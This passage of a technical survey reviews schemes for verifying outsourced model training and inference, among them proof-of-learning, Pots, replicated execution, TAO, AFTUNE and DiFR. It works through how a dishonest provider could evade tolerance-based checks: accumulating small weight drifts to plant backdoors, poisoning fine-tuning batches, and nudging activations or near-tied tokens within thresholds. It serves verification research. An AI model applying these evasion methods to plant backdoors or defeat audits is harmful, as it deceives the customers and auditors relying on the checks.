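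Choi and colleagues also used a relative measure, dividing the difference between g and g′ by their average length. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. Retraining one segment exposed a prover who had secretly added 5% extra data from GitHub, a site that hosts computer code, or 50% more of the ordinary web text.

They found a test for forged checkpoints that needs no retraining. A model does noticeably better on examples it has just trained on, but checkpoints that an attacker makes by interpolating between two models don't show this effect. Testing 1% of the training data was enough to see the difference. They concede that their protocol doesn't catch small additions of data or small changes to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor.

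### Drift from one checkpoint to the next

Another weakness of segment-by-segment checks is that the verifier always restarts from the prover's own checkpoint, W_t. A passing check therefore shows only that W_{t+k} is close to what honest training from W_t would give. Whether W_t is itself correct depends on an earlier check with the same tolerance.

Suppose δ = 0.01 and the prover shifts the weights by 0.01 in the same direction during every segment. Each segment passes. After 100 segments the shifts add up to

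100 × 0.01 = 1

which is the distance between two unrelated models. If the verifier halves δ, the prover needs 200 segments. Random audits don't help, because there is no segment that fails.

This worst case assumes that training carries each shift forward unchanged. Later steps may instead undo a shift that makes the model worse at its task, and backdoors can fade if nothing reinforces them, though training can also magnify a shift. But in a real run, honest error can far exceed the δ needed to rule out a large drift. The CIFAR-10 run has 780 segments of 100 steps, so ruling out a total drift of 1 would take a δ below 1/780, or about 0.0013. Zhang and colleagues measured an honest error of 0.033 for segments of that length, about 26 times as large.

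Checking shorter segments can let a prover drift further. If the verifier checks each step separately, the honest error per check falls to about 0.001, but there are 78,000 checks. A prover who deviates by that much at every step can drift by about 78 in total, compared with 26 for the longer segments. This happens because honest errors partly cancel as steps accumulate, but a prover can choose errors that add up.

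A backdoor needs a distance far smaller than 1. The ResNet-20 backdoor of Garg and colleagues that worked 91% of the time changed the weights by 4.2% of their Euclidean norm. For the ResNet-20 models that Fang and colleagues trained, the norm averaged 55.5 and the reference distance 71.5, so a change of that relative size would be a distance of about 0.033. That equals the honest error for one 100-step segment. With δ = 0.008, the prover could spread the change over the last five segments, where little training remains to undo it. Nobody ran the attack this way, so this only compares sizes, but it suggests that the tolerances that stopped the forged logs were too loose to stop tampering.

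Reproducing the training bit for bit, for instance with a log of how the prover's hardware rounded, would remove both the drift and the need for a tolerance.

### Training checks since 2025

Newer schemes mostly change when the comparison happens or what it compares, instead of looking for a better δ. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes proof-of-training-steps for language models, in which an auditor checks a training step as soon as the trainer finishes it. The auditor starts from the same weights, freezes most of the model, and repeats the step only for the final layers, beginning with the one that produces the logits. It then compares those layers with the trainer's, using a threshold based on how much honest runs vary. Skipping the other layers made the check up to three times faster than the training step.

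The tests covered four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. The dishonest trainer declared a clean batch but replaced part of it with examples carrying a trigger, to make the model refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones. With 10% of the batch poisoned, a small Llama model refused 56% of harmless requests that contained the trigger, though this varied widely between runs. In the other three models, poisoning at that rate pushed the last layer visibly further from the auditor's version than honest training did. In the Llama model, the auditor could detect the attack from the last layer alone only when 50% of the batch was poisoned, but could detect it at lower rates by also checking a few of the layers before it. Trainers who hid three extra poisoned steps between checks were easier to catch, with distances more than three times larger.

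This works because both parties use the same hardware and check one step at a time, which keeps the honest error small. When Seddik and colleagues checked several steps at once, detection got worse because the frozen layers fell out of date. The comparison leaves out the early layers, so it would not detect a trainer who edited those layers' weights directly, without using poisoned data. Each check also begins from the trainer's latest weights, so the layers that the auditor does compare can still drift.

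A customer with no computing power can hire several cloud providers and compare their results. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) split training into stretches of a few thousand steps and send some of them to every provider. Honest providers should return similar models, while malicious providers that don't collude should return models that differ from the honest ones and from each other. The customer measures the distance between every pair of models, finds the tightest cluster of distances, and tests whether a given provider belongs to it. The tolerance therefore depends each time on how much the honest providers' models differ.

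A malicious provider again used a near-zero learning rate, this time while training on poisoned data, so its weights stayed close to the common starting point. The backdoored models' weights became indistinguishable from those of clean models. Two models with almost the same weights can behave differently, so the researchers switched to a distance called Zest, which compares how models respond to many partly masked versions of the same images. Attackers who knew the method, and even the images, couldn't bring their backdoored models' Zest distances into the range of honestly trained models.

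In 15 trials with 16 providers each, half of them malicious, the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest provider. Its tolerance depends on how closely the honest providers' models agree. When the customer raised the learning rate tenfold, the clean models spread so far apart that the method could no longer find their cluster. The main version of the test needed about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy, and Zest works only for classification models.

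The customer also has to repeat the stretch of training that the provider tampered with. If the provider tampers with one stretch out of 45 and the customer repeats nine at random, the chance of covering the altered one is 20%. Comparing behaviour cannot expose the signature-based backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, so the customer would have to compare the weights to find it.

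## TAO: three widths of tolerance on activations

After training, a provider can't change the hashed weights unnoticed, so it has to tamper with the activations during the run to change an answer. In TAO, a verification system presented at EuroSys 2026 (called NAO in an earlier draft), Yao and colleagues directly tested how much a tighter tolerance helps against such tampering. They attacked the same models under three tolerances: a worst-case bound, a narrower bound that holds with high probability, and empirical thresholds taken from real GPUs. For the two language models, the worst-case bound was 100 to 1,000 times looser than the differences between GPUs.

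### Narrowing a dispute to one operator

TAO is for open-weight models, which a challenger can download and run. The model's owner publishes three hashes in advance, covering the weights, the thresholds and the computation graph. The graph lists the model's operators (basic steps such as a matrix multiplication) and which operator feeds which. The tested models had 1,000 to 5,000 operators.

The prover runs the model and publishes a hash of the input, the output and details of its GPU and software. The result becomes final unless someone challenges it within a set period. A challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if the outputs differ by more than the thresholds. The prover then splits the computation into two or more parts and commits to the numbers that pass between them. The challenger names the first part whose output is too far from the challenger's own result, and so accepts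 everything before it. They repeat this with the named part until one operator remains whose inputs both parties accept. With two parts per round this takes 11 to 13 rounds, and the challenger's recomputation takes between 0.4 and 1.2 times the compute of running the model once.

Blockchain systems settle disputes about ordinary programs in a similar way. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that every instruction in those systems has exactly one correct result, so the search ends at the first instruction where the two parties' records differ. On GPUs of different types, two honest records could differ almost from the start, so TAO needs a tolerance both to guide the search and to judge the last operator.

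The challenger has two ways to get that judgment. If the prover's output breaks the worst-case bound, the challenger demands a program-checkable proof that it doesn't, and the prover loses if it can't supply one. If the output is within the bound but still looks wrong, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output is within the empirical thresholds. Enforcing the worst-case bound therefore depends only on arithmetic, but enforcing the narrower empirical thresholds depends on an honest majority of committee members.

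### Bounds for a sum

Both theoretical bounds start from the error in a single sum. Suppose a computer adds n numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ one at a time. Each addition multiplies the running total by a factor (1 + δ), where δ is no larger than the unit roundoff u. The first number goes through all n − 1 additions, so the final total contains x₁ times n − 1 such factors. A product of m of these factors differs from 1 by at most mu/(1 − mu), which is almost exactly mu when mu is small. Applying this to every term gives the worst-case bound:

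|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ about (n − 1)·u × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

No term can go through more than n − 1 additions, so the bound holds for any order of addition and therefore covers every honest GPU.

For independent errors that average to zero, the multiplier shrinks from about n·u to about 4u√n. Yao and colleagues chose the factor of 4, which makes the bound hold with at least 99.93% probability.

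For a sum of 4,096 terms in float32, the multiplier is 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ in the worst case and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ in the probabilistic version, 16 times smaller. If the terms add up to 2 but their absolute values add up to 50, the worst-case bound allows an error of 0.012, or 0.6% of the answer. The probabilistic bound allows about 0.04%. For a sum of n terms, the ratio between the two multipliers is √n/4, so the bounds differ most for models that compute long sums.

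For an operator with several steps, TAO adds up the error step by step. Softmax, for example, turns scores into probabilities by subtracting the largest score, exponentiating the results, summing them and dividing each result by the sum. Each step adds its own rounding error and passes on the error from earlier steps, multiplied by how strongly its output responds to its input. TAO stops this calculation at the end of the operator because Yao and colleagues consider it impractical to carry bounds through an entire deep network.

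A strict worst-case bound would be twice as wide, because the check compares the prover's output with a reference that also contains rounding errors, and two honest results could fall on opposite sides of the exact answer. The factor of two hardly matters for language models, since honest results fall far inside the bound.

### Thresholds measured on GPUs

To set the empirical thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on an RTX 4090, an RTX 6000, an A100 and an H100. For every operator, input and pair of GPUs, they computed the absolute and relative differences between corresponding numbers in the two outputs, then recorded these differences at set percentiles, from the smallest to the largest. For each operator and percentile, they took the highest value across all inputs and GPU pairs and multiplied it by 3 as a safety margin.

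These thresholds are much narrower than the theoretical bounds for BERT-large, a language model used in these tests to classify text, and for Qwen3-8B, which writes text. In Qwen3-8B, honest differences were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, while the theoretical bounds were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻². In ResNet-152, an image classifier, both were around 10⁻⁵.

A percentile profile limits how many numbers in an output may be far off, but not which ones. A prover can put the largest permitted differences wherever they have the most effect, so the top of the profile matters most for security. However, to show that 50 inputs were enough, Yao and colleagues report how stable the thresholds were at the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. The largest differences usually take more data to estimate than middle percentiles do.

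The thresholds are also wider than the final check needs. Each GPU ran the whole model during calibration, so the difference measured at any operator included differences carried over from earlier operators. At the end of a dispute, the committee starts from inputs that both parties accept, so the only remaining difference comes from rounding in the one operator being checked. A second set of thresholds, measured from identical inputs, would probably be narrower and would not cause honest provers to fail more often.

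### What the attacks achieved

The attacker in these tests knows the weights, the input, the thresholds and the rules of the dispute. It can add a change to the output of any operator during the run, as long as each change stays within the tolerance. It picks a wrong answer as its target and uses gradients to search for changes that bring the target's score above the correct answer's. The answer is a category for BERT-large and ResNet-152 and the next token for Qwen3-8B.

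Yao and colleagues sorted the targets into five groups by logit gap, the difference in score between the model's own choice and the target. The table gives the highest success rate in any group. For the group with the smallest gaps, the last two columns show how far the average failed attack on Qwen3-8B moved the scores towards the target.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B | Shift, in logits | Share of gap closed |
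|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% | 18.9 | 98% |
| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 7.31 | 40% |
| Half the probabilistic bound | 0% | 0% | 0.8% | 5.87 | 31% |
| Empirical thresholds × 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.05 | 11% |
| Empirical thresholds × 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.45 | 7.9% |
| Empirical thresholds × 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 | 4.2% |

Tighter tolerances reduced the success rate of attacks. On BERT-large, switching from the worst-case to the probabilistic bound reduced it from as much as 58.6% to zero. On Qwen3-8B, the same switch reduced it to at most 2.4%, and only the empirical thresholds stopped every attack.

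In the failed attacks on Qwen3-8B, tripling the width under the empirical thresholds raised the shift from 0.77 to 2.05 logits. This is nearly proportional, as one would expect for small changes, whose effects on the output roughly add up. A wider tolerance lets the attacker overcome a larger logit gap, and no width in this range marks a point where attacks stop working.

Honest runs raised no false disputes at any of the three widths, so for these four GPUs the safety factor of 3 more than doubled the attacker's reach without preventing any false disputes. The factor is meant to allow for inputs and machines that the calibration didn't include. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU or software version may exceed the old thresholds, and they suggest a committee ruling followed by an update for that setup.

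ResNet-152 is an exception to the rule that empirical thresholds are tighter. With the safety factor of 3, its empirical thresholds let attackers close 12% of the smallest gaps, compared with 6.7% under the probabilistic bound. A verifier that enforced whichever threshold was narrower would do better than one that used either alone.

### How far to trust the zeros

The zeros for the empirical thresholds come from 1,250 attempts, with five random targets for each of 250 inputs. If the attempts were independent and the true success rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)¹²⁵⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.24%, so the result is compatible with rates up to that level. But the attempts aren't fully independent, because five of them share each input. In the extreme case that each input is vulnerable to all five targets or to none, the limit rises to 1.2%.

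Even that limit describes random inputs and random targets, whereas a real attacker can choose the requests where tampering is easiest and may have a better search method. Under the worst-case bound, the average failed attack on Qwen3-8B closed between 89% and 98% of the gap, depending on the group. Many of these failures must have been near misses, so a longer search would probably have raised the success rate above 12.6%. A failed attack doesn't prove that the tolerance is tight enough, because the optimiser may simply have stopped in the wrong place. Similarly, in attacks on proof-of-learning, a new forgery succeeded after tighter settings had stopped the first.

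The attacker also had no part in making the models. A company that both trains and serves a model could build it to react strongly to some small change, as in Zamir's proof. The company would also publish the thresholds, so someone else would have to repeat the calibration.

The random targets make the largest difference. If a shift of 0.77 logits closes 4.2% of the gap, the gap is about 18 logits. A gap of d logits means that the model gives its top choice e^d times the probability of the alternative, so in the easiest group the attacker was trying to force a token tens of millions of times less likely than the model's top choice. In the hardest group the gap was about 26 logits. An attacker who writes long answers can usually succeed by closing a much smaller gap.

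### Near-ties in long answers

A language model generates text one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. When two machines always choose the top-scoring token, a single differing token "permanently forks the two sequences" (*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*). An attacker therefore has many chances to change an answer, and will pick the positions where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores.

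Such places are common. In *Vega-Fafnir*, Khan and R (2026) found that the gap between the top two logits was 0.375 or less at 10.9% of positions in text from Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller relative of Qwen3-8B, in bfloat16. Checking several tokens at once instead of one at a time, adding padding to the prompt, or processing four prompts together changed between 60% and 69% of the 128-token answers. The gap was 0.375 or less at all 296 places where the texts first diverged. In *Text Speeding Itself Up* (2026), which used float16, the median gap over 30,000 positions was 3.0, and 1.1% of positions had a gap of at most 0.023.

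Under the narrowest empirical thresholds, the average failed attack on Qwen3-8B moved the scores by 0.77 logits. That is about twice 0.375 logits, and the top two tokens are within 0.375 logits of each other at 10.9% of positions. If an attacker could move the runner-up by 0.77 logits, it could choose the token at more than one position in ten, or about 14 times in a 128-token answer. Under the probabilistic bound, the average shift was 7.31 logits, well above the median gap between the top two tokens.

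Nobody has run this attack, and the comparison mixes different models and number formats. The highest-scoring tokens are often similar, so a change in the activations may raise or lower their scores together, which would make the runner-up harder to move than a random token. Still, the distances are so much shorter than those in the TAO tests that the zero success rate there is weak evidence about long answers.

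Flipping near-ties also limits what the attacker can make the model write. Both tokens are plausible to the model, so the result resembles an answer it might have given anyway. Even so, a flip can sometimes change whether the answer is correct. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching several models between bfloat16 and float16 on the same hardware changed 49% to 100% of answers. With Qwen2.5-3B, the switch changed whether the final answer was correct in 19% of school maths problems. In a programming test with the same model, only 26.2% of the programs matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. These flips were accidental, but an attacker could pick the ones that change the outcome.

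Tightening the tolerance can't remove this opening. The thresholds at × 1 are already the largest differences that honest GPUs showed, so lower thresholds would reject honest provers. The verifier would need thresholds about 33 times narrower to reduce the attacker's reach from 0.77 logits to 0.023, where only about 1% of positions would be exposed.

The attacker can shift the logits this far because its changes to thousands of operators all push the same way, whereas honest differences point in random directions and stay around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ at every depth of the network. A challenger who reruns the whole model should therefore see a difference in the final logits tens of thousands of times larger than honest noise. But the dispute ends with recomputing one operator from the prover's own inputs, so the prover should win if each operator's own change is within its threshold. This is the same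 problem as drift between checkpoints, with operators in place of training segments. Letting the committee rerun the entire model from the original input for the one disputed token would expose the accumulated difference, but each member would have to run the whole model instead of a single operator.

### The tie-break rule

The version of the protocol that Yao and colleagues tested covers a single output. For longer answers, they propose that the prover also hash the logits and the chosen token at every step. A dispute would first find the earliest wrong token and then the operator responsible for it. Tokens before the disputed one could become final in the meantime.

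TAO proposes a rule for near-ties that both parties commit to in advance. If several tokens score within a set margin of the top one, the model must choose the one that comes first in a fixed order. Alternatively, both parties can compute a random choice from a seed based on published data. With either version, no one can blame rounding noise for the choice between nearly tied tokens.

Suppose the margin is 0.1, token A scores 10.00 and token B scores 9.95, and B comes first in the fixed order. The rule selects B, and still selects B if noise moves its score to 9.94 or 10.01. But if token C comes before both and scores 9.90, a change of 0.001 decides whether C falls within the margin, and so whether the rule selects C or B and how the rest of the answer continues. The rule moves the sensitive point from a gap of zero to a gap of 0.1, and nothing suggests that gaps close to 0.1 are much rarer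 than gaps close to zero.

Du and colleagues tested something similar. When the top two logits were less than 0.001 apart, they rounded logits to steps of 0.001 and broke ties in favour of the lowest-numbered token in the vocabulary. This had no effect on agreement between bfloat16 and float16, because changing the format typically moved a logit by about 0.026, so the scores often landed in different steps. TAO uses float32, where honest noise is far smaller, so honest parties would disagree less often. But an attacker who can move scores by 0.77 logits can still push tokens into or out of the margin at will.

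The verifier could instead demand an exact match only at near-ties. Khan and R's experiments suggest that this is hard. Their program recomputed a token in the reference way whenever the top two scores were close, but it still relied on numbers saved from earlier, faster steps. Of 100 answers, 58 still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without the safeguard. When the program also recomputed the saved numbers from the answer so far, all 100 matched, but this took 7.2 runs of the model per token instead of one. A token's score depends on everything before it, so an exact match at one position requires an exact match at nearly all earlier ones.

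### Penalties and outside gains

TAO also relies on money. The prover and the challenger each put down a deposit, and whoever loses the dispute forfeits a penalty. Let R be the payment for a request, C the cost of computing it honestly, c the lower cost of a shortcut such as a smaller model, S the penalty and q the probability that a cheat gets caught. An honest prover earns R − C. A prover who takes the shortcut earns (1 − q)R − qS − c on average. Honesty therefore pays better when

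q(R + S) > C − c

Suppose the payment is 1.2 cents, honest computation costs 1 cent, the shortcut costs 0.3 cents, and cheats are caught with probability q = 5%. The penalty must then exceed 12.8 cents for honest work to be more profitable than cheating, which is a modest deposit. A tighter tolerance helps by raising q, but even a fairly loose one would catch a swapped model, so q depends mostly on how often someone checks.

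If a prover tampers within the tolerance, every check passes, so q is zero. The left side of the inequality is then also zero, and the penalty has no effect, however large it is. Yao and colleagues deal with this by assuming that targeted cheating costs far more than the reward.

For an ordinary request the assumption is reasonable. Suppose a search takes 1,000 steps, each using about three times as much compute as running the model once. The attack then uses about 3,000 times as much compute as the honest answer, so a prover who cares only about the payment would lose money.

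The computation is small in absolute terms. In the TAO tests, one run of Qwen3-8B took about 485 billion operations. At about three times that per step, 1,000 steps would take around 1.5 quadrillion. A GPU that sustains 10 trillion operations a second would finish in about two and a half minutes.

Let T be the cost of the attack and G what the attacker gains outside the payment. Tampering within the tolerance pays off when

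G > T − C

The comparison no longer includes the payment or the penalty. In the loan example from Goldwasser and colleagues, a bribe for approving one application could easily be worth thousands of times more than a few minutes on a GPU. The applicant could also write the application with the provider, who could then finish the search before submitting it and so avoid the time pressure that Jin and colleagues see as the practical obstacle. The same problem arises when rival states verify an agreement, since neither runs its data centres to earn the verifier's fee.

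The deposits may also discourage challengers. Someone who reruns the model, sees that the final logits are far off and opens a dispute would lose it if every operator passes, and would forfeit the penalty. Against an attacker with outside gains, the protection depends on how few answers a change within the tolerance can reach. The TAO tests suggest that this protection is strong for decisions with a wide logit gap, such as most of BERT-large's classifications, where even the empirical thresholds at × 3 let attackers close less than 1% of the gap, but it is absent for close decisions, such as a loan that the model nearly approves.

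## AFTUNE: number format and the room left for attacks

In the TAO tests, Yao and colleagues varied the tolerance and counted how many attacks succeeded. Jin and colleagues, who describe the auditing system AFTUNE in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, instead searched for the smallest change that would alter a model's output and compared its size with the honest error in different number formats. The two overlapped in bfloat16, but in float32 the honest error was far smaller, which left a gap.

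### Recomputing a block in an enclave

AFTUNE is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model and then run it. The provider may not want to hand over the model's weights, so AFTUNE's check runs in an enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or alter. Enclaves are slow and have little memory. Training ViT-Large, an image model, entirely inside one took 31 times as long as on a GPU, and larger language models didn't fit.

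The enclave therefore repeats only small blocks of the work, each covering a few consecutive layers and training steps. By default, a block covers four layers and eight steps. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and fine-tuning it on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 takes 128 steps, so the work divides into eight groups of layers and 16 groups of steps, or 128 blocks.

During training, the provider hashes the states at the edges of the blocks. These are the activations and gradients that pass between groups of layers at every step, and the weights at the start and end of each group of steps. Neighbouring blocks share an edge, so the provider hashes it only once. Later the customer picks some blocks at random. The enclave loads a block's recorded starting state, checks it against the hashes, repeats the computation, and accepts the result if

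‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where y is the output that the provider recorded, ŷ is the enclave's own output and τ is the tolerance. It compares gradients and updated weights in a similar way. When the provider runs a finished model, each request counts as a single step and the enclave repeats only the forward computation.

Hashes alone expose several kinds of cheating. The customer hashes the training data, so the provider can't swap in poisoned examples undetected, and the provider must publish the hash of the base model before any contract exists. The tolerance matters when a provider tampers with the numbers inside a block. It can't be zero, because the provider computes on a GPU and the enclave on an Intel CPU, and the two round differently.

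### Noise and attack in three formats

Jin and colleagues used projected gradient descent to find out how small a harmful change to the activations can be. This method takes many small steps, each in the direction that most helps the attack, and pulls the change back whenever it exceeds a size limit. The attacker could alter the activations at every block edge, with the goal of causing either any wrong prediction or a particular one. The tests covered two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models, DINOv2-Giant and ViT-Large, with blocks of different lengths.

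In bfloat16, many of the successful changes were no larger, or only slightly larger, than the error of an honest recomputation. In those cases, a tolerance that accepts the honest error also accepts the attack, while a tighter one rejects honest providers. Some schemes accept this limitation. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026), which proposes a different check, treats any change within its calibrated error budget as floating-point noise and does not count it as a detectable attack.

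In float32, the honest error was orders of magnitude below the smallest successful change for every model and block length. In float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, the honest error was negligible, but Jin and colleagues think this is more separation than a verifier needs. They recommend float32 as the minimum for checking a model's answers. In bfloat16, no choice of τ could have separated honest errors from successful changes, because the noise floor makes them overlap.

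*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) gives independent evidence on how much the format matters. The experimenters ran activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations, at different batch sizes and counted how many probe verdicts flipped by the 20th generated token. No verdicts flipped in float32, 0.63% flipped in float16, and 3.6% flipped in bfloat16. Most flips happened because the text had changed. Where the text still matched, 0.04% of verdicts flipped in float16 and 0.28% in bfloat16. This sevenfold difference is close to the eightfold difference in the two formats' unit roundoffs.

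The same experiment suggests that running only the verifier in float32 doesn't help. Comparing a bfloat16 run with a float32 run flipped 4.4% of the verdicts, slightly more than comparing two bfloat16 runs. So the provider has to run the model in float32 as well. Standard GPUs support the format, as Jin and colleagues point out, but it doubles the memory for weights and activations and slows down the matrix multiplications. Their system ran in bfloat16 by default, and its recording added 4% to 14% to the response time of Llama-3.1-8B. Those percentages don't seem to include the slowdown from switching to float32.

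### Longer and shorter blocks

The length of a block also affects the noise. The enclave starts each block from the state that the provider recorded, so rounding differences from earlier blocks don't carry over. Within a block they accumulate, because each layer works on the slightly wrong output of the previous one and adds its own error. If each layer adds a similar amount and passes on what it receives unchanged, the error after n layers is between √n and n times the error of one layer, as in long sums. Errors in the weights build up the same way when the enclave repeats several training steps. However, Yao and colleagues found no systematic build-up with depth in TAO, so the growth rate seems to depend on the model and the setup.

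Shorter blocks lower the noise and allow a smaller τ, which should make tampering harder, but they also give the attacker more edges to alter. Jin and colleagues found that the smallest successful change got smaller as the blocks got shorter.

A simplified model shows how the two effects compare. Suppose the attacker has to move the output by D, there are B edges, and a change of size δ at any edge moves the output by gδ. If the attacker changes all the edges equally, it needs

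δ = D / (B·g)

Llama-3.1-8B has about eight edges for an attacker to alter with blocks of four layers and about 16 with blocks of two, so halving the block length halves the change needed at each edge. The noise per block falls by a factor of 1.4 to 2, so the ratio of attack to noise stays the same at best and may get slightly worse for the verifier. Shortening the blocks can therefore let a verifier tighten the tolerance without gaining any protection, much as in the earlier case of drift between training checkpoints.

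Real edges aren't equally sensitive. The smallest successful changes were mostly in late layers and the largest in early ones, which Jin and colleagues explain by the shorter path to the output. At the very end of a language model, leaving aside a normalisation step, a single matrix turns the last activation into logits. Let w_a be the row of that matrix for the token the model prefers, w_b the row for the token the attacker wants, and d the logit gap between them. The smallest change to the last activation that closes the gap has length

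d / ‖w_a − w_b‖

and no later layer can dampen it. An early change has to pass through dozens of layers first, and some of them may weaken it or turn it in another direction. A verifier who uses one tolerance for the whole model has to set it for the late layers, where the attacker needs least. A separate tolerance for each edge would avoid giving the late layers any of the slack that noisier parts of the model need.

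Shorter blocks do help by spreading the same tampering over more blocks that a random audit can hit. Jin and colleagues calculated the odds for a provider who alters 10% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B at a single step, when the customer checks half of the relevant blocks. With blocks of four layers, the tampering falls in one block and the audit finds it 50% of the time. With blocks of two layers, it falls in two and the chance rises to 75%. Both numbers assume that the enclave detects any tampered block it checks, which again depends on the noise floor. Shrinking the blocks from four layers and eight steps to two layers and four steps raised the overhead of training this model from 21% to 36%.

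### Poisoned weights

Fine-tuning also gives a provider a chance to alter the weights between two hashes. Jin and colleagues tested two such attacks in bfloat16. One inserted a backdoor that gave a chosen output whenever a trigger appeared, while keeping the model's answers to clean inputs intact. The other made the model answer specific examples wrongly. Both could change every weight and searched for the smallest total change that worked. Jin and colleagues required each attack to succeed on only one example, to make the attacker's task as easy as possible.

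Successful changes were still orders of magnitude larger than the error in honestly recomputed weights. So even with bfloat16, a tolerance could be set between the two here, unlike in the activation tests.

The learning rate probably explains much of this. In the tests, the language models were trained by default with plain stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00001. The weights barely move in eight steps at that rate, so even a 10% error in the gradient changes them very little. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale each weight's update, so a small gradient can still move a weight by about the full learning rate, and honest runs could drift further apart. Jin and colleagues compared the two optimisers for time and storage but not for error, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain with AdamW.

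Two published backdoor attacks were even easier to spot. BadEdit writes a trigger directly into a model's weights, and Concept-ROT makes a whole concept the trigger, in this test "Computer Science". The researchers applied each attack to four layers of Llama-3.1-8B and had the verifier check the affected blocks, each covering two layers and eight steps. Both attacks produced outputs far from the clean values. But neither was designed to stay within a tolerance, so these results mostly show that this kind of check catches attackers who don't know about it.

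A provider who does know about it could spread the change over many blocks, like the drift between checkpoints in proof-of-learning. The comparison measures the whole poisoned change against the noise in one block. Suppose the attack needs a change 1,000 times larger than the honest error, and the tolerance is just above that error. The 2,048-example runs in these tests have 16 groups of steps, so the provider would have to deviate by about 62 times the honest error in each group, and any check would detect it. Jin and colleagues mention a customer who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples. In batches of 16, that is 18,750 steps, or about 2,340 groups of eight. The provider would then need to deviate by less than half the honest error per group, and every block would pass.

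Nobody has tested this slower version, and later training could undo some of the change. But the result suggests that the margin in the weight tests protects short fine-tuning jobs much better than long ones. For a long job, the customer could compare the final weights with a full recomputation of the run, though that would give up the savings that made AFTUNE practical.

### The time to compute an attack

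Jin and colleagues also point to time pressure as an obstacle to tampering, though not as a guarantee against it, because a provider answering live requests would have to find the change while the customer waits. In their tests, an ordinary request to Llama-3.1-8B took 341 milliseconds. At about three times that per step, a 100-step search would take more than a minute and a half.

This is a reasonable argument for a chat window, but an attacker who knows a request in advance can finish the search before the request arrives. This can happen when a customer colludes with the provider, as in the loan example, when the request is a standard test question, or when many customers send a request in the same words. Other requests aren't urgent. A company that sends 50,000 contracts to be summarised overnight won't notice an extra two minutes on one of them.

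The provider could also send a false answer immediately and then search for activations within the tolerance that lead to it. The deadline for the hashes limits the time for this search, so a verifier who relies on latency should demand the hashes together with the answer. Even this doesn't stop a change that works for many requests, such as a fixed vector added to the activations, because the provider needs to compute it only once. It is an open question whether such a vector could be small enough to fit within a tight tolerance.

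Latency offers no protection during fine-tuning, which already takes hours. Whether the weight check is worth using depends entirely on how large the attack is compared with the noise.

### How firm the float32 margin is

The results of Jin and colleagues' single-example weight attacks are strictly an upper bound on the change an attacker needs, not a lower bound as they call it. A successful attack shows that a change of that size is enough, but a smaller one might also work. The same is true of the activation attacks, which used one optimiser and a limited set of inputs. This doesn't weaken the conclusion for bfloat16, since a better search could only make the overlap worse. The float32 recommendation is less secure, because it depends on the attacks that the researchers happened to find.

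A better optimiser would have to find changes orders of magnitude smaller to close the margin, but the choice of input can also close it. The formula for the last activation shows that the change an attacker needs is proportional to the logit gap. In *Text Speeding Itself Up*, the median gap was 3.0, and 1.1% of positions had a gap of at most 0.023. If the tested requests had gaps of about 3 and float32 left a thousandfold margin, an attack would fit inside the noise wherever the gap is below about 0.003. If small gaps are evenly spread, that is roughly one position in 700. A long report would give the provider a few such positions, each a choice between two words to which the model gives almost equal probability.

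## DiFR: tolerances on sampled tokens and compressed activations

TAO and AFTUNE compare activations, which the prover has to record and hash. Karvonen and colleagues propose two lighter checks under the name DiFR. Token-DiFR uses only the text the customer already receives, and Activation-DiFR adds a few bytes of compressed activations. In both, the verifier combines scores from many tokens before applying the tolerance, so the checks are very good at finding changes that affect every answer but can miss a change to a single token.

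### Scoring tokens against a shared seed

A language model usually picks its next token at random, with probabilities that depend on the logits. Many servers do this with a procedure called the Gumbel-max trick. For each token i in the vocabulary, the server draws a random number gᵢ from a fixed distribution, multiplies it by the temperature T and adds the token's logit ℓᵢ:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

It then outputs the token with the highest total z. A generator produces the numbers gᵢ from a seed, so anyone who has the seed can recreate them. A verifier with the seed therefore knows which token the prover should have picked, unless small differences in the logits change the result.

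To check an answer, the verifier feeds the prompt and the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass. This gives the logits for every position at once and typically runs three to five times as fast as generating the text. At each position, the verifier adds the recreated random numbers and finds its own choice, t̂. The prover's token t* gets the score

z(t̂) − z(t*)

If the tokens match, as more than 98% do, the score is zero. Suppose the verifier's totals are 12.40 for "declined", 12.37 for "refused" and 7.40 for "approved". A prover that wrote "refused" scores 0.03, which a small rounding difference could explain, while a prover that wrote "approved" scores 5. The verifier computes each position's totals from the prover's own preceding text, so one different token doesn't distort the scores of later tokens.

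Servers usually exclude very unlikely tokens before sampling. If the verifier's filter excludes the prover's token, the score is infinite, so the verifier caps every score. It then averages the scores over a batch of tokens and applies the tolerance to this average.

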